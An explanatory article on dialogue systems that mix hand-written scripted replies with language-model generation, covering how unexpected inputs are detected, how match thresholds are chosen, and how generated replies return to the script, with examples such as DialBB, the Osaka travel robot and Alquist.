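# Dialogue systems that combine scripted replies with language-model generation

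## Scripted replies, generated replies and a system that uses both

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or voice. Examples include website chatbots, voice assistants and talking service robots. For decades, people wrote these programs' replies in advance, along with rules for choosing among them. Around 2020, language models, which compose new sentences, became good enough to take over part of this work. A hybrid system uses both hand-written rules and a language model to decide what the user hears or reads. Typically, it uses the rules for inputs its designers foresaw and the model for everything else.

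An utterance is one turn of speech or text by the user or the system. A scripted reply is a system utterance that people wrote and checked before deployment, and a generated reply is one that a language model composes during the conversation. An intent is a category of user utterance that the designers anticipated, such as questions about opening hours, which would include "When do you close?" and "Are you open on Sundays?" An unexpected input is a user utterance that has no scripted reply, and the fallback is whatever the system does when no intent matches.

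Marek's (2023) doctoral thesis at the Czech Technical University in Prague, *Dialogue Management for Conversational AI*, distinguishes local intents from global ones. Local intents apply only at a certain point in the conversation. After asking about favourite cuisine, for example, the program checks whether the answer is Greek or Italian. Global intents, such as a request for help or for a repetition, apply at many points. To apply the right local intents, the program has to track the dialogue state, which holds the current position in the script and anything the user has established so far, such as a name or a favourite food.

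### How a script moves forward

Many practical systems store their script as a state transition network. *DialBB* (Nakano and Komatani, 2024) illustrates one with a conversation about sandwiches. Each state has a system utterance and transitions to other states. In one state, the program asks what kind of sandwich the user likes, and three transitions lead out of it. If the user names chicken salad, the program moves to a state where it says it loves those too. If the user names a sandwich that the program has no entry for, it stores the name and moves to a state where it inserts that name into a question about what the sandwich is like. The third transition has no condition, so the program takes it when the other two fail and apologizes for not understanding the user.

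DialBB is a software framework that Nakano and Komatani built to teach people how dialogue systems work. It stores the network in a spreadsheet. According to the specification, DialBB's *Built-in Block Classes*, each transition has its own row, with columns for the starting state, the system utterance, the conditions, any actions to carry out and the next state. After each user utterance, the program checks the rows for the current state in order and takes the first transition whose conditions hold. The last row for each state must be a default transition, which has no conditions, unless the designer turns on an option that makes the program stay in the current state and repeat its last utterance.

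### Where a script runs out

In 2022 a team at Osaka University used DialBB to build OSbot, a travel-agent robot that ran on rules alone. The team entered it in the Dialogue Robot Competition, a Japanese contest in which research groups program a humanlike android to advise tourists. *Team OS's System for Dialogue Robot Competition 2022* (Kubo, Yanagimoto and colleagues, 2022) includes the spreadsheet's section on food. The robot asks what the customer usually eats when going out, and three rows cover the answer.

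| Example answer | Condition, tested from the top | Robot's next utterance |
|---|---|---|
| "I like noodles." | The answer contains a food | Professes a liking for noodles and asks about favourite restaurants |
| "I eat what I want at the time." | The sentiment is neutral or positive | "Eating delicious food makes us happy!", then the next question |
| "Nothing special." | None | "Okay", then the next question |

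The bottom row gives a bland reply that fits almost anything, but the middle row can give an odd one. Suppose a customer responds by asking where to park. The question mentions no food, and if the sentiment analyser scores it as neutral, the rules select the remark about delicious food.

*Alquist 3.0* (Pichl, Marek and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example from the team's chatbot for Amazon's Alexa, composed from patterns in real conversations. The bot asks for the user's name, the user asks why fire trucks are red, and the bot greets the user as Red. The team also reviewed 100 conversations by hand and traced each incoherent reply to a component. Topic-change detection accounted for 44% of the errors and intent recognition for 28%. Only 4%, including errors like the fire-truck example, came from the dialogue manager, which picks the next step. In many of the bad turns, then, the script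 may well have held a suitable reply that the program failed to find.

Designers can make users less likely to say something the script doesn't cover. Kubo and colleagues had OSbot give its own example answer before asking a question, so that customers knew what sort of thing to say, and they favoured sentences that depended little on the customer's last words. This worked well enough for third place in the preliminary round. But the 2022 task was narrow, since the customer only had to choose between two sights. The following year the organisers asked for a day's itinerary in Kyoto. Another team's system had read out prepared sentences in 2022. According to *Team Irisapu Project Description for DRC2023* (2023), writing sentences for the new task would have taken an enormous amount of work and still left gaps, so the team switched to OpenAI's GPT-3.

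Marek notes that users may find a system pushy and unintelligent when it keeps steering the conversation with question after question. He thinks a stock apology such as "I don't understand you" is usually adequate in systems with a single practical task. In open conversation, users notice the repetition after a few rounds and rate the experience poorly. *Emora STDM* (2020) describes another framework for building state networks, which provides a catch-all "error transition" and automatically logs every input that ends up there, so that developers can extend the script. This helps later users, but not the person who has already received the stock reply.

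### What a language model adds

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words. To produce a reply, the system feeds it the conversation so far, picks a likely next word, adds that word to the text and repeats the process until the model signals the end of the reply. This works on any input, so the user always gets a reply, even to a question the designers didn't foresee.

Generating replies during the conversation also means that nobody can read them beforehand. Marek points out that designers can search a script in advance for false, explicit or harmful content, but can hardly predict how a model will respond in a given situation. Nakano and Komatani cite hallucination, the production of fluent but false statements, as a reason why a language model alone is not always practical. Models have become more accurate and better at following instructions since Marek wrote in October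 2023, which makes bad replies less likely, but there is still no chance for a person to approve each reply before the user hears it.

### The Osaka travel agent of 2023

For the 2023 competition, the organisers put their androids behind counters in two real travel agencies, in Nagoya and Fukuoka. *Overview of Dialogue Robot Competition 2023* (Minato, Higashinaka and colleagues, 2024) reports that each customer had about ten minutes to plan a one-day visit to two sights in Kyoto. Every team used a large language model that year. Only one team had done so the year before, and that team won the award for best performance.

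The Osaka group kept its spreadsheet and added a language model. Yanagimoto, Kubo and colleagues (2023) explain in *User-adaptive Tourist Information Dialogue System with Yes/No Classifier and Sentiment Estimator* that with rules alone, the robot could only give safe, generic replies to unexpected utterances. For each system utterance, the team prepared a range of possible user utterances. If the customer's answer matches one of them, the robot speaks a reply written by a person. Otherwise, the system calls GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, and the robot speaks the model's reply. Yanagimoto and colleagues don't specify what counts as a match, though Nakano and Komatani describe the robot's language understanding as keyword-based. The robot finished second in the competition.

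A conversation with the robot has four phases. The first is an icebreaker, small talk about travel in which the robot collects places that the customer has visited or hopes to see. When the customer's mood seems positive, GPT-3.5-turbo writes a follow-up question. If the customer names several places, the robot asks which one matters most, and the model extracts the name from the answer. In the second phase, the robot and customer agree on a theme, which can be history, nature or other. In the third, the robot presents three sights on that theme that are close together and that the customer hasn't yet seen. The model writes a description of each sight from an introductory text in the travel company's database and answers the customer's questions. The robot then asks whether the sight appeals. In the last phase, the robot proposes a plan with two stops and gives reasons that refer back to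 the icebreaker, and the model again answers the customer's questions.

The robot therefore uses GPT-3.5-turbo both to respond to unexpected utterances and to write replies at points where the designers knew in advance that they would want generated text. They could not list every question a visitor might have about a temple, but they could predict when visitors would ask them.

The system uses two smaller machine-learning components to turn the customer's answers into a plan. One is a yes/no classifier. The team had found that hand-written patterns could not cover all the ways of agreeing and declining, so it further trained BERT, a language model that developers use mainly for sorting text. The classifier takes the robot's question and the customer's answer and outputs yes, no or other. It needs the question because "I went last year" can mean yes or no depending on what the robot asked.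 The team trained it on Hazumi, a collection of conversations between people and a dialogue agent, and on conversations from tests of the team's own system.

The other component uses the transcript of the customer's speech to estimate how much they are enjoying the conversation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team trained separate versions for people under 50 and over 50 because they believed the two groups express their feelings differently. The system chooses a version based on the customer's age, which image-recognition software estimates. Sights the customer said yes to become candidates for the plan, and if those don't settle the two stops, the system picks a sight the customer sounded positive about. Yanagimoto and colleagues report no accuracy figures for either component, so readers can't tell how often the system mistook a polite refusal for a yes when making the plan.

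The team kept the states, conditions and scripted replies in the DialBB spreadsheet, separate from the program code, where it could easily review and change them. For debugging, the team had a language model play the customer, with prompts that varied traits such as age and gender, and collected the logs. The current manual, DialBB (2026), describes a ready-made tester of this kind, which stops each conversation after 15 turns by default. Simulated customers can expose dead ends in a network of states with little effort, but they are a less reliable guide to how the system will perform in a busy shop, where people hesitate and the speech recogniser mishears them.

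### One expected and one unexpected answer

In this invented example, every line the robot speaks was hand-written in advance. The robot has just described a temple garden to a customer and asks whether she would like to visit it. She answers, "Yes, that sounds lovely." Her words match a candidate answer that the designers prepared for this question, and the classifier outputs yes. The system records the garden as a possible choice for the plan. The robot acknowledges her answer and moves on to the next sight.

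Suppose she answers instead, "My mother uses a wheelchair. Could she get round it?" No candidate matches, and the classifier outputs other. Under rules like those of 2022, she might have heard "Okay" and then the next question. The 2023 design sends her words to GPT-3.5-turbo, which might write that the main path is level and suits wheelchair users. This answers her question, but its accuracy depends on the information the model was given. If the database entry covers only the garden's history and opening hours, the claim is a guess, and the customer can't tell. The robot's own question also remains unanswered, so the dialogue state holds neither a yes nor a no for the garden.

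### Decisions for every hybrid system

The designer of a hybrid system has to decide when it should leave the script. Many systems score how well an input fits the prepared categories and treat it as expected only if the score reaches a set level, called the match threshold. A low threshold might let the wheelchair question pass as interest in the garden, much as "red" was accepted as a name. If the threshold is too high, "Yes, that sounds lovely" could go to the model, and the customer would get an unchecked sentence even though a checked one was ready.

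The designers must also decide what the model may write. The Osaka team let it compose whole replies, follow-up questions and descriptions of sights. DialBB now also lets a designer limit the model to part of an utterance, by writing the beginning and end and putting an instruction to the model in the middle. Retrieval limits a reply's content rather than its length, by looking up stored text and giving it to the model as the basis for the reply. The robot described sights this way.

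After a generated reply, the system has to return to the script. The robot in the garden example could repeat its question, or it could go on to the next sight and leave the answer blank. DialBB also offers sub-dialogues, which are detours that end at a state the designer chose in advance. In every case, the system needs to record what the customer said during the detour in the dialogue state. Otherwise the robot may later suggest, for example, a steep hillside shrine to a family with a wheelchair.

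The remaining choice is what to check and how quickly. Kubo and colleagues reviewed the logs of their 2022 robot several times to make sure its Japanese honorifics suited a travel agent. They could do so because the sentences existed before any customer arrived. An output check, meaning a test that a generated reply must pass before the user sees or hears it, has to do the same work while the customer waits. Minato and colleagues found that teams' efforts to shorten or disguise the wait had a significant effect on customers' impressions, so a slow check has a drawback even when it catches errors. Yanagimoto and colleagues describe no check between GPT-3.5-turbo and the robot's voice.

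## Recognising an unexpected input

A hybrid system can misjudge an input in two ways. It can treat an unexpected input as expected, which is a miss, or treat an expected input as unexpected, which is a false alarm. Lowering the match threshold leads to more misses, and raising it leads to more false alarms.

### Four ways to look for a match

The oldest method is pattern matching. Designers list words or phrases for each intent, and the program searches the utterance for them. If it finds none, it treats the input as unexpected. Such lists are fast to search and easy to inspect, but a list for opening hours that contains "close" and "open" will miss "What time do you lock up?" and wrongly match "Can you open a window?"

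Designers still use pattern matching where a few phrases matter a great deal. *KumbhDoot* (Sakalkar, Singh and Raskar, 2026) describes an assistant for pilgrims at the Kumbh Mela, a Hindu festival. The program checks each message against a list of emergency phrases before it looks for an intent, and a match triggers fixed guidance. In the published algorithm, however, the program first searches a store of earlier answers, so an emergency message that resembles an old question closely enough would skip the emergency check.

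The second method compares meanings instead of words. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from a sentence. Sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings. To compare two embeddings u and v, programs usually compute their cosine similarity, (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which is 1 if u and v point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The program stores embeddings of example utterances for each intent, finds the example most similar to the new utterance and accepts that example's intent if the similarity reaches the match threshold. KumbhDoot does this with about 520 examples in English, Hindi and Marathi, covering 26 intents.

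Similarity works less well when unexpected inputs concern the same subject as expected ones. A bank's chatbot may have a reply about lost cards but none about damaged cards, and questions about the two sound much alike. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions to a bank, treating 38 intents as known and 39 as unknown. To catch 95% of the unknown requests, a cosine score had to reject 99.7% of the known ones. The score used the internal representations of Llama 2, a general language model, and a network built for comparing sentences might do better.

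The third method is a trained classifier, which learns from labelled utterances and outputs a probability for each intent. If the highest probability is below a threshold, the program treats the input as unexpected. However, the probabilities always add up to 1 across the known intents, so the classifier can assign a high probability to one of them even when none fits. Designers can add a category for unexpected inputs, but they then need training examples for it, which are hard to anticipate.

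The fourth method is to give a language model the list of intents and the user's utterance, and instruct it to pick an intent or answer "unknown". This method needs no training examples, and designers can add an intent by editing the list, but it takes longer and costs more.

### Precision, recall and an older benchmark

Researchers measure detectors by their precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really were unexpected, and recall is the share of unexpected inputs that the detector flagged. Neither is enough on its own, since a detector that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision.

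Many studies use CLINC150, a test collection introduced in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019). It has 22,500 short questions and commands in 150 intents, from bank transfers to jokes, and 1,200 that match none of them. The 1,200 resemble the others in style and often in topic. They were hard to collect, as only about 69% of the questions that paid workers wrote for this purpose fell outside the 150 intents.

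A 2019 study compared three ways to detect unexpected inputs: a threshold on the classifier's probability, an extra category for unexpected inputs, and a separate yes/no classifier that runs first. BERT, the best classifier for expected inputs, picked the right intent for about 96% of them, but with a threshold it caught only 52% of the unexpected inputs. The open-source toolkit Rasa caught the most of any system, 66%, after training on 250 examples of unexpected inputs.

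### The detector in Alquist 4.0

Konrád, Pichl and colleagues (2021), in *Alquist 4.0*, describe a later version of the chatbot from the fire-truck example. Its scripts are branching conversations, and at each point the program chooses among a few local intents, the global intents and "out-of-domain", their term for an unexpected input. It works as follows:

1. The program computes an embedding of the user's utterance.
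2. It calculates the cosine similarity between that embedding and the training examples of each local and global intent, and sorts the results so that local intents take priority.
3. It discards intents whose similarity is too low. If none remains, it classifies the utterance as unexpected and calls a text generator, which the next section describes.
4. Otherwise, the best match determines whether the utterance goes to the classifier for local intents or the one for global intents. That classifier makes the final choice.

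The third step uses two thresholds, one fixed and one dynamic. Designers set the fixed threshold by hand, mainly for global intents, which could otherwise interrupt any conversation. The program calculates the dynamic threshold from the average similarity of the two closest training examples in each intent. An intent with near-identical examples therefore presumably needs a closer match than one with varied examples. Using both thresholds gives designers some control without requiring them to tune every intent.

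The classifiers in the last step use logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Konrád and colleagues chose it because it trains quickly and works with few examples. Detecting unexpected inputs depends entirely on similarity, and therefore on the quality of the embeddings, rather than on logistic regression. On an adapted version of CLINC150 with 15 intents at a time, averaged word embeddings gave a recall of 44%, while the sentence encoder that the team recommended reached 89%.

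The team also checked the program's decisions by hand on utterances from real conversations.

| Program's decision | Really local | Really global | Really unexpected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local intent | 3,451 | 23 | 35 |
| Global intent | 0 | 472 | 0 |
| Unexpected | 0 | 15 | 238 |

The program flagged 253 utterances as unexpected and was right about 238, a precision of 94%. There were 273 unexpected utterances in all, so its recall was 87%. It assigned the 35 it missed to local intents, as one would expect from a design that favours them, and the user heard a scripted reply meant for something else. The 15 false alarms were all global requests.

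Konrád and colleagues prefer misses to false alarms because staying in the script keeps the conversation consistent. Larson and colleagues prefer false alarms because a miss gives the user a completely wrong response, while a false alarm only leads to a message that asks the user to try again or explains what the system can do. The disagreement makes sense because the two systems respond differently to a false alarm. Larson's example, a personal finance assistant, sends a harmless stock message, whereas Alquist hands a conversation that the script could have handled well to a text generator from 2021.

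### Choosing the threshold

A simple rule takes both views into account. Let p be the chance that the best-matching scripted reply fits, and let a be the cost of a scripted reply that doesn't fit. The expected cost of using the script is then (1 − p)a. Let q be the chance that a generated reply is unacceptable, and b the cost if it is. The expected cost of generating is qb. The system should use the script when

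(1 − p)a < qb, which is the same as p > 1 − qb/a.

Suppose 2% of generated replies are unacceptable, so q = 0.02. If an unacceptable generated reply does ten times as much harm as a misplaced scripted one, the scripted reply is the better choice when p is above 0.8. If it does twice as much harm, p must be above 0.96. A system for vulnerable users may therefore have reason to use a lower threshold than a chatbot about films, and accept more odd scripted replies to avoid a few harmful generated ones.

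Under this rule, a threshold can also become outdated when the generator changes. If 20% of generated replies are unacceptable and each is twice as bad as a misplaced script, the system should use the script whenever p exceeds 0.6. If a better model cuts q to 2%, the threshold rises to 0.96. Alquist's preference for misses may have been right for its 2021 generator, but a designer who replaces the generator should reconsider the threshold.

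Estimating p is the hard part in practice, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the reply fits. Designers can group logged utterances by score, have people judge how often the scripted reply fitted, and set the threshold at the score where that share reaches the required p. One threshold for the whole system is a compromise, because some wrong replies, such as a cancelled booking, do more harm than others, such as a misplaced joke. If generating a reply makes the user wait, the designer can add a penalty for the delay to qb, which lowers the required p.

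Li and colleagues use only expected inputs to set the threshold for flagging an input as unexpected. They score M expected inputs kept out of training and choose the threshold so that about a fraction ε of them would trigger a false alarm. The probability of a false alarm on a new expected input is then at most ε + 1/(M + 1), or 5.2% when M is 500 and ε is 5%. This is useful to a team that has no record yet of unexpected inputs. The guarantee holds only if future expected inputs resemble the earlier ones, and it doesn't limit how many unexpected inputs the system misses.

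### Language models as detectors

Language models recognise many intents without training, but they don't always answer "unknown" when they should. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar, 2025) reports tests of open models on conversations between visitors and a receptionist robot in a hospital. Llama 3 70B picked the right intent for 87% of expected utterances. For unexpected ones, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 6 out of 100, while a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 36.

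Castillo-López and colleagues then used a BERT classifier for the inputs it could classify with high confidence and passed the rest to a language model with a shortened list of intents. The list included the most probable intents, added until their probabilities totalled at least 85%. DeepSeek's F1 score for unexpected inputs was 45 with this list, up from 33 when it received the uncertain inputs with the full list. This suggests that models are worse at rejecting every option when there are more of them. The collection has only 29 conversations, so the exact figures are uncertain.

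Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, used CLINC150 to compare Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model, with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. They trained RoBERTa on the benchmark's own examples but gave Haiku only the list of intents. Haiku detected 85.6% of the unexpected inputs, while RoBERTa detected 58.1%. Rodrigues and Vas conclude that the language model is the better choice where detecting unexpected inputs is critical for safety.

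Their published rates also allow a count of the other errors, which makes the comparison closer.

| Result on CLINC150 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected inputs caught, out of 1,000 | 856 | 581 |
| False alarms, out of 4,500 expected inputs | about 158 | about 11 |
| Wrong intent chosen, out of 4,500 expected inputs | about 328 | about 169 |

A user gets a misplaced scripted reply when the system misses an unexpected input or picks the wrong intent. Haiku causes fewer of these than RoBERTa on the benchmark, where 18% of inputs are unexpected. In the Alquist conversations, only about 6% were. If the error rates stayed the same at that share, 1,000 inputs would lead to about 77 misplaced replies with Haiku and 62 with RoBERTa. The two would cause the same number if about 11% of inputs were unexpected. A team therefore needs to know how often its users leave the script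 before it can choose a detector from benchmark scores.

RoBERTa also took 2.4 milliseconds per input, compared with a median of 981 milliseconds for Haiku. But it can only output the intents it was trained on. When Rodrigues and Vas split the benchmark into two imaginary apps and trained RoBERTa on one, it got none of the other app's intents right, while Haiku scored about 94% on both. For a company that sets up a new list of intents for every customer, this limitation may matter more than the other differences.

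### Sending only the doubtful cases to a model

Since a classifier is fast and usually right about familiar inputs, several teams call a language model only when the classifier's prediction is uncertain. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built around a classifier that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day at Telepathy Labs. A separate function measures how poorly a new utterance can be reconstructed from patterns in the training data. If the result is above a threshold, Llama 3.1 8B receives the classifier's three most probable intents, with descriptions, and either chooses one or labels the input out of scope.

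The team trained Llama to recognise unexpected inputs without collecting any. It made two examples from each training utterance, one with the right intent among the options and one with three wrong intents, where the correct answer was "out of scope". On the company's own data, with every utterance sent to Llama, this training raised recall for unexpected inputs from 40% to 70%, while precision stayed at about 51%. About half of the flagged inputs were therefore expected. This is much worse than the CLINC150 results and shows that real user utterances can be harder than benchmark questions. Sending every utterance to Llama did not improve the overall F1 score, which was 0.850, compared with 0.857 when only the more uncertain utterances were sent. With that selective approach, Llama can't correct a miss if the classifier's result looks reliable, because it never receives the input.

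*Controlled Yet Natural* (Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman, 2025) describes Lilobot, a program that plays a bullied child so that volunteers can practise for a children's helpline. Lilobot has more than 2,000 example utterances, each labelled with an intent. When a trainee writes a message, the program retrieves the examples whose embeddings are closest to the message's and puts them in a prompt with their intents. A language model then picks the best intent or returns "unknown". If the result is "unknown", a language model writes the child's reply. An earlier version put all the examples in the prompt and was slower.

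To test the matcher, Al Owayyed and colleagues prepared 12 messages containing 14 intents in total. The language model identified all 14, the older rule-based matcher identified 12, and four human coders identified a median of 13. The test was small and every message matched at least one intent, so it shows that the new matcher recognises expected messages well, but not how reliably it returns "unknown" for unexpected ones.

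A system can also handle doubtful inputs separately. *Hybrid AI for Responsive Multi-Turn Online Conversations with Novel Dynamic Routing* (Pattnayak, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-support system at Oracle that compares the user's question and the recent conversation with each intent. By default, the system gives a scripted answer if the similarity is above 0.85, and uses retrieval to generate an answer if it is 0.5 or less. In between, a language model combines the scripted answer with a retrieval-based one.

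On 10,000 queries, this system answered 95% correctly in an average of 180 milliseconds. Retrieval alone reached 91% in 380 milliseconds, and scripted answers alone reached 53% in 68 milliseconds. These results depend on the mix of queries, 30% of which the team had classed as out of domain, where scripts could do little. A generated answer counted as correct if it was 90% similar to a reference answer, so a reply with one wrong number might pass.

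The Oracle system adjusts the upper threshold for each intent after every 100 interactions. It adds λ(N − P), where N is the rate of thumbs-down ratings, P is the rate of thumbs-up ratings and λ sets the step size. Complaints therefore make the system less likely to use that script. As written, though, the rule keeps lowering the threshold of any intent that gets more praise than complaints, and the threshold stops changing only when the two are equally common. The system could gradually start giving a popular scripted answer to questions it doesn't fit. The cost rule above avoids this because it depends on how often the script fits and how serious each error is.

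### Rewriting an unclear utterance

Some inputs look unexpected only because the user left something out. A driver who asks about the weather in Gangnam and then says "What about tomorrow?" has made an ordinary request, but the second utterance mentions neither the weather nor the place. *LLM ContextBridge*, by Chun, Rim and Park, describes a Hyundai system for such cases. Rules handle fixed commands such as "Navigate home". A language model rewrites other utterances more clearly, using the conversation so far, and the result goes to the car's existing intent classifier. "Let's go there" can become "Let's go to Starbucks". If the driver says "It's too noisy", the system can ask whether to lower the volume and, after a yes, pass on "Turn down the volume".

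Chun and colleagues tested this on 13,138 utterances with 282 intents. The existing rules and classifier were right 89.6% of the time, and rewriting by GPT-4o raised this to 91.7%. GPT-4o alone, without the classifier, was right 63.6% of the time. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which is weaker in Korean, rewriting reduced accuracy to 78.2%. A bad rewrite can make the classifier mislabel a request it would otherwise have labelled correctly.

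The gain was larger in conversations of several turns, where the share of good results rose from 15% to 60%. GPT-4o simulated and graded these conversations, which could favour a system built on GPT-4o, but three human evaluators who rated 60 dialogues also found a large improvement. On single commands, the average response time rose from 0.27 to 0.85 seconds.

Rewriting also prevents some misses. When a driver asked "Should I open or close the window?", the old system opened the window. The new one treated the question as conversation, so it could ask what the driver wanted.

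### Misheard words and stray speech

In voice systems, speech recognition errors can turn an expected request into unexpected words. Schneider, Mercier and colleagues studied a German-language smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people in *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026). In a question about cups of coffee, its speech recogniser transcribed "Tassen" (cups) as "Tasten" (buttons). About 6–7% of all requests scored too low to match an intent and went to the fallback. The team collected these requests over six months, kept those that opened a conversation, removed duplicates and labelled the remaining 3,030.

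| What the utterance really was | Share |
|---|---|
| Speech not meant for the assistant | 70.6% |
| A clear request that the assistant could handle | 24.1% |
| A clear request that it could not handle | 3.4% |
| An unspecific request | 1.7% |
| Several requests at once | 0.2% |

Only about one in thirty fallback inputs was a clear request for something the designers hadn't provided. Much of the rest was background conversation or television, including what seems to be the warning at the end of a medicine advertisement. A hybrid system that sent every fallback to a language model would mostly be responding to speech that wasn't directed at it. The labels are based only on transcripts, so some are guesses about what users meant.

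Schneider and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out stray speech first. A logistic regression on sentence embeddings did this with 91% accuracy in about 40 milliseconds, nearly all of it for computing the embedding. The best of the small language models they tested, Gemma 4, reached 89% and took more than 200 milliseconds. Another, Qwen 3.5, fell to 45% when its prompt included examples, because it classified nearly everything as intended for the assistant. Schneider and colleagues agree with Larson and colleagues about which errors are worse. Responding to stray speech or starting the wrong function can drive users away, while an unnecessary clarifying question adds one turn.

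A log of fallbacks contains only the inputs that the detector flagged. Misses like Alquist's 35 never appear in it, because the system treated them as matches. To count them, a team also has to review a sample of the inputs that the system accepted.

Language models seem to handle transcription errors better than simple classifiers do. Rodrigues and Vas converted 120 requests from CLINC150 to speech, added noise and transcribed the recordings. With the loudest noise, the transcripts had a word error rate of 29%. Haiku's accuracy fell from 98.3% on clean speech to 92.5%, while a word-frequency classifier's fell from 92.5% to 80.0%. They did not test RoBERTa this way, so it is unclear how much a stronger classifier would narrow the gap. KumbhDoot uses a simpler method, correcting common recognition errors before it looks for a match.

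### Two requests in one utterance

Suppose the robot from the previous section asks whether the customer would like to visit the garden, and she answers, "Yes, that sounds lovely, but could my mother get round it in a wheelchair?" Her reply combines an expected answer with an unexpected question. A detector that classifies the whole utterance may accept it because of the "yes", and the robot then moves on without answering her question. If the detector rejects the utterance, the language model may answer the question while the system fails to record the "yes".

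How often an utterance has more than one intent depends heavily on the setting. *A Generative Model for Joint Multiple Intent Detection and Slot Filling* (2026) cites a finding that 52% of utterances in an internal Amazon dataset had more than one. In *MIntRec2.0* (2024), a collection of dialogue from television shows, annotators found a second probable intent in only 136 of 3,230 utterances, or 4.2%. The smartwatch figure is lower still, but it covers only inputs that had already failed to match. Designers therefore have to check their own logs instead of relying on a general figure.

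Most single-intent classifiers reduce an utterance to one embedding, which makes it hard to separate two requests, as the survey *Multi-Intent Spoken Language Understanding* (2025) explains. An alternative is to score each intent independently and accept all that pass a threshold. *Multi-Intent Recognition in Dialogue Understanding* (2025) describes a BERT classifier that works this way and performed best with a threshold of 0.5. This method finds two expected intents in one utterance, but once one intent passes, the classifier does not indicate whether part of the utterance remains unexplained.

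Splitting the utterance into clauses deals with this more directly. *Known Intents, New Combinations* (2026) proposes a model that is trained on single-intent utterances and then analyses longer ones clause by clause. The paper also argues that existing tests are too easy because the same combinations of intents occur in both the training and test data. In a hybrid system, each clause could go through the detector separately, so that the "yes" updates the dialogue state and only the wheelchair question goes to the language model.

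KumbhDoot makes a rough estimate of a message's complexity from its length, the number of subject keywords and the presence of words such as "and". It sends complex messages to a component that breaks them into parts. It might send a pilgrim's question about "food and water" there unnecessarily, or fail to send a message that asks two questions without a joining word. Sakalkar and colleagues have not yet measured how often either happens.

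## Generating a reply and returning to the script

Once a system has classified an input as unexpected, it has to compose a reply and then return to a point where the script applies. Returning to the script is often harder. Language models can respond to almost anything, but designers write each scripted line assuming that the conversation has gone as planned, and a generated reply can take it off that plan. The reply may contain a question whose answer the script doesn't use, or an offer of a service that the system doesn't provide.

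### What the model receives

For each reply, the program sends the model a text called a prompt, which is the model's only access to the script, the dialogue state and the company's database. If the prompt contained only the travel-agency customer's question about wheelchair access for her mother, "Could she get round it?", the model would have no information that "it" was a temple garden. Designers therefore add other material to the prompt, and each item prevents a different kind of bad reply.

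| Item in the prompt | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Recent turns | The model can't tell what "it" refers to, or asks for something the customer has already said |
| Dialogue state, including the question still open | The reply reopens a settled choice or leads away from the open question |
| Role description | The robot chats about its own children, or speaks too casually for a travel agent |
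| Retrieved facts | The model guesses whether the paths are level |
| Example replies | The reply sounds unlike the scripted lines around it |
| Limits on length and topic | The reply runs to a paragraph, or starts a subject that the script doesn't cover |

Adding more material to the prompt doesn't always help. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See and colleagues, 2020) describes Chirpy Cardinal, Stanford's entry in the Alexa Prize, an Amazon contest in which university teams build chatbots for users of its voice assistant. The Stanford team kept the prompt below 800 tokens (words or pieces of words) to save time. Even with the recent turns in the prompt, their model, a version of GPT-2, often asked for information the user had already given and confused its own earlier statements with the user's. The system in *Hybrid LLM-Embedded Dialogue Agents for Learner Reflection*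 (Sharma, Sha and colleagues, 2026) used a much newer model but still received only the last ten turns, because models tend to drift when the conversation in the prompt grows long.

*Alquist 5.0* (Kobza, Čuhel and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar problem with long-term memory. The chatbot could store summaries of what a user had said and add them to later prompts, but the model then kept returning to subjects the conversation had already covered. The team left the memory out of the public version. It seems that a program needs to check whether a stored fact is relevant before adding it to the prompt.

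Kobza and colleagues also print the prompt for their main model. In it, they describe the model as a family-friendly AI, ask for a single polite utterance and warn against changing topics too quickly. They add, "You don't own anything. You don't have any children nor pets!" A model trained on human conversations would otherwise probably talk as if it had a home and family. When the program has looked up a fact, they tell the model to use it only if it is relevant, since a search can easily return something that isn't.

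Example replies are hardest to supply for unexpected messages, where they would help most. Lilobot, the simulated bullied child from the previous section, uses a language model to answer both expected and unexpected messages. When a message matches an intent, Al Owayyed and colleagues give the model the trainee's message, a description of the child, the child's current goal and four replies that people wrote for that intent. When no intent matches, the prompt is similar but has no example replies, because nobody wrote any for unforeseen messages. A designer could still include a few lines from elsewhere in the script to show the model how the child talks, even though their content wouldn't fit.

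### Alquist 4.0's generator

Early generators couldn't follow written instructions like these, so designers had to control them through training. Alquist 4.0, the 2021 chatbot whose detector the previous section described, passed unexpected inputs to DialoGPT, a model trained on 147 million Reddit exchanges. Konrád and colleagues trained DialoGPT further on smaller collections of conversations. They used software to label each sentence as a question or a statement, split turns that mixed the two, and began each training example with a marker for its form. In a live conversation, the program chose a marker and the model wrote a reply in that form.

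DialoGPT generated several replies at once, and a second model ranked them. The ranker was trained on 133 million pairs of Reddit comments with their votes and follow-ups, and the version tested predicted which reply would receive the most upvotes. This ranking favours lively replies over dull ones, but it doesn't directly measure whether a reply is true or whether the script can continue from it.

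Whether the reply is a question or a statement determines who speaks next. If it is a question, the system has to wait for the user's answer, which will probably be another unexpected input. The system can follow a statement immediately with a scripted line. Konrád and colleagues give an invented conversation as an example of both. Alquist asks what the user does in their free time, and the user says they draw pictures, which the script doesn't cover. The model generates a question about what kind of pictures, and the user says portraits. The program then requests a statement, so the model generates a remark that portraits are hard to make, and Alquist immediately adds a scripted question about visiting galleries.

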